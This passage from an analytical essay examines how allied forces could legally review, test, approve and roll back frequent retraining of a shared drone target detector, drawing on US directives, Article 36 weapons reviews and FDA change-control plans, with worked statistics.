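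The American memorandum NSPM-11 also requires that no company or adversary be able to "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That provision does not mention allied governments. But if B's government hires a company to retrain the shared detector, and the new version loads automatically onto American drones, the company would have the power that the rule forbids. An American approval step would solve this and also serve as a release gate. Transfers from the United States to its allies need permission too, because the directive puts transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under existing rules on technology security and foreign disclosure.

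### When retraining calls for a legal review

A weapon also needs a legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, which include Australia and the United Kingdom, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including for the "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

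Neither text settles whether retraining makes a weapon new or modified. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. On a strict reading, a state must then review a weapon every time it retrains the detector, because the detector's weights determine what the weapon attacks. Retraining also changes the error rates that the lawyers relied on when they approved the earlier version.

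The objection is mostly that review takes too long. In his memorandum, Hegseth asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within about ten days, which is fast for a weapons review. If engineers retrain every two days, five newer versions will be ready by the time the lawyers finish reviewing one. The force would always be flying an old version, even when a newer one corrects a dangerous error.

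A looser reading requires a review only when the weapon's function changes. Retraining on more pictures of the same tanks would count as maintenance, while adding a new class of target would require a review. This is practical, but a weapon can become less lawful to use without changing function. If version 1 labels two buses in 1,000 as tanks and version 2 labels 20, version 2 is more dangerous to civilians, even though the weapon's purpose and warhead are the same. A lawyer who hasn't seen version 2's error rate cannot judge whether the weapon still distinguishes well enough between military and civilian vehicles.

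Lawyers could instead review the retraining process once and approve every version that stays within stated limits. They would be approving weapons that do not yet exist, so the soundness of the approval would depend on those limits. The limits should include a maximum rate at which the detector labels civilian vehicles as targets, measured again for each version. For a limit of 1%, testers could use 299 stored pictures, each of a different bus, and reject any version that labels one as a target.

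This last approach is the most workable for frequent retraining, as long as some changes always go back to the lawyers. These changes should include a new class of target, a new kind of terrain, any reduction in the operator's role, and any version that exceeds the limit on civilian vehicles. The launcher would go back to the lawyers because it is a new class of target. It is also the class most likely to endanger civilian trucks, because launchers sit on truck chassis.

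### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same conflict between frequent updates and slow reviews. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device together with the device. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application, but other changes may need one.

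A plan for the shared detector could permit retraining on more images of tanks, trucks and cars from the cameras already in use, with the same network design. It would specify the test images, a limit for each class and nation on errors the old version did not make, and the steps for returning to that version. Engineers could then release such an update within hours. Adding the launcher would fall outside the plan because it gives the detector a new purpose. Once that change was approved, the allies could extend the plan to cover more launcher images.

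The plan also requires engineers to choose the tests before they know which version will have to pass them. They cannot then lower a pass mark just because a commander wants the new version quickly.

The comparison with medicine fails in several ways, and most of them make the military case harder:

- Tumours do not change their appearance to deceive a scanner. An enemy does, so a test set that the FDA could accept for years may be useless to a force after a week.
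- Doctors can often learn the truth later from a biopsy. Drone crews may never find out what they saw.
- The FDA is independent of the company. A force that approves its own updates is both the applicant and the regulator, and it is also the organisation that suffers if the update comes late.
- One regulator decides for the whole American market. Three allies have three authorities, and a plan that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.
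- Patients generally stand to benefit from the device that puts them at risk. The passengers on a bus do not benefit from a drone that may mistake it for a tank.

An alliance can make testing more independent by letting another member's testers judge each update against the plan. Those testers would have no stake in the engineers' success, though they might want the new version just as much.

### A release decision for the shared detector

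Suppose B's engineers finish version 2 in the evening, and the allies want to fly it the next morning. The detector runs on unarmed surveillance drones, and an analyst looks at every detection. The allies know from the earlier test on 1,000 images that version 2 learned to detect the launcher but got much worse at finding C's tanks in snow. It also labelled six of the 300 cars as tanks or launchers.

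They begin with the claims they need and compare each with the evidence. The table gives 95% confidence limits, calculated as if every image showed a different vehicle.

| Claim about version 2 | Test result | What the result supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 90% of tanks on A's and B's terrain | 231 of 240 | At least 93% | Accept |
| Finds at least 90% of tanks in snow | 36 of 60 | At least 48% | Reject |
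| Finds at least 75% of launchers in the district where B photographed them | 85 of 100 | At least 77% | Accept as a hint for analysts |
| Labels fewer than 5% of cars as tanks or launchers | 6 of 300 | Fewer than 4% | Accept while an analyst checks every detection |

The argument for using version 2 on the next morning's flights has some weak points. All the launcher images come from one week, and the analysts have little experience with the new label. Version 2 also gets six tanks from A and B wrong that the earlier version got right, so a tester should look at those images before anyone signs. If all six show tanks beside buildings, for instance, version 2 may be a poor choice for a town even though it passed overall.

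Each nation decides for its own aircraft. A and B accept version 2, while C refuses it and keeps version 1. If C could veto the release for everyone, A and B would have to go without the launcher class because of a problem with snow, which their drones never fly over. If the majority could overrule C, its drones would miss four tanks in ten. C can still partly benefit from version 2 by running it on a ground computer and showing its analysts only the launcher reports, with a warning that nobody has tested them in snow.

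A shared veto makes sense in one case, suspected corruption. Any of the three should be able to stop the exchange of models for 24 hours if it finds signs of tampering, because a corrupt contribution could affect them all. To extend the stop, it would have to show the others its evidence.

Within each nation, the engineers who trained the model should not approve it. A test officer decides which claims the evidence supports. The commander then decides whether to use the model, and may restrict its use further but may not extend it beyond those claims. A more senior officer must sign any exception, for example if a commander wants to fly version 2 in snow because jamming has grounded everything else. The exception lapses after a day.

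A and B first load version 2 on a few drones and watch the first 20 flights closely. If a fault appears on one flight in ten, they have an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears on one flight in 100, the chance is only 18%. The limited first use therefore protects against common faults, such as a model that crashes when the camera changes its zoom, but A and B have to use the log to find rarer ones.

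The approval lasts 14 days. It ends sooner if snow falls in A's or B's area, if engineers change a camera, or if analysts see netting on more than an agreed share of vehicles. When it ends, the drones keep flying, but analysts treat all the detector's reports as hints until somebody renews the approval. To renew the claim about tanks, the testers need new evidence, such as a test on 61 tanks that were not in the original test, with no more than two missed. Rerunning the test on the original images would only show that the software has not changed.

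**Rollback.** Every drone also carries version 1, and the crews practise switching back to it before the first flight. The allies agree beforehand on when to switch, because people who have waited for a new version are slow to give it up. Each day, A checks the detector against 30 of its own tanks, whose positions it knows, and returns to version 1 if the detector misses four or more. The check doesn't include enemy tanks, but a sudden drop in detection would probably affect them too.

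If the true miss rate is 4%, this rule causes an unnecessary rollback on about 3% of days. If the rate has risen to 20%, the rule has an 88% chance of catching it on the first day. Over 14 days, a good version has about a 35% chance of at least one unnecessary rollback. That risk is acceptable here because the force loses only the launcher class, for a few hours, while testers look at the missed tanks. A force that finds these rollbacks too disruptive could require a second check before switching, but it would then fly a bad version for longer.

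Testers should include version 1 in every test of a new version, so that the force has current evidence about the model it would return to. If version 1 was last tested a year ago, the force would know no more about it than about the model it had just withdrawn. After a rollback, analysts also have to find and recheck the reports that version 2 placed on the shared map, because switching the software does not remove version 2's mistakes from the map.

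The same evidence would not justify loading version 2 on an armed drone that chooses its own targets. At the measured rate, such a drone would mark about two of every 100 cars it passed as targets, and given the uncertainty in the test, the true figure could be nearly four. An analyst can discard those reports in seconds. Without the analyst, the allies would need a far lower limit on the share of cars marked as targets, a separate test on buses and trucks, and a new legal review. American forces would also need the approval of the three senior officials.
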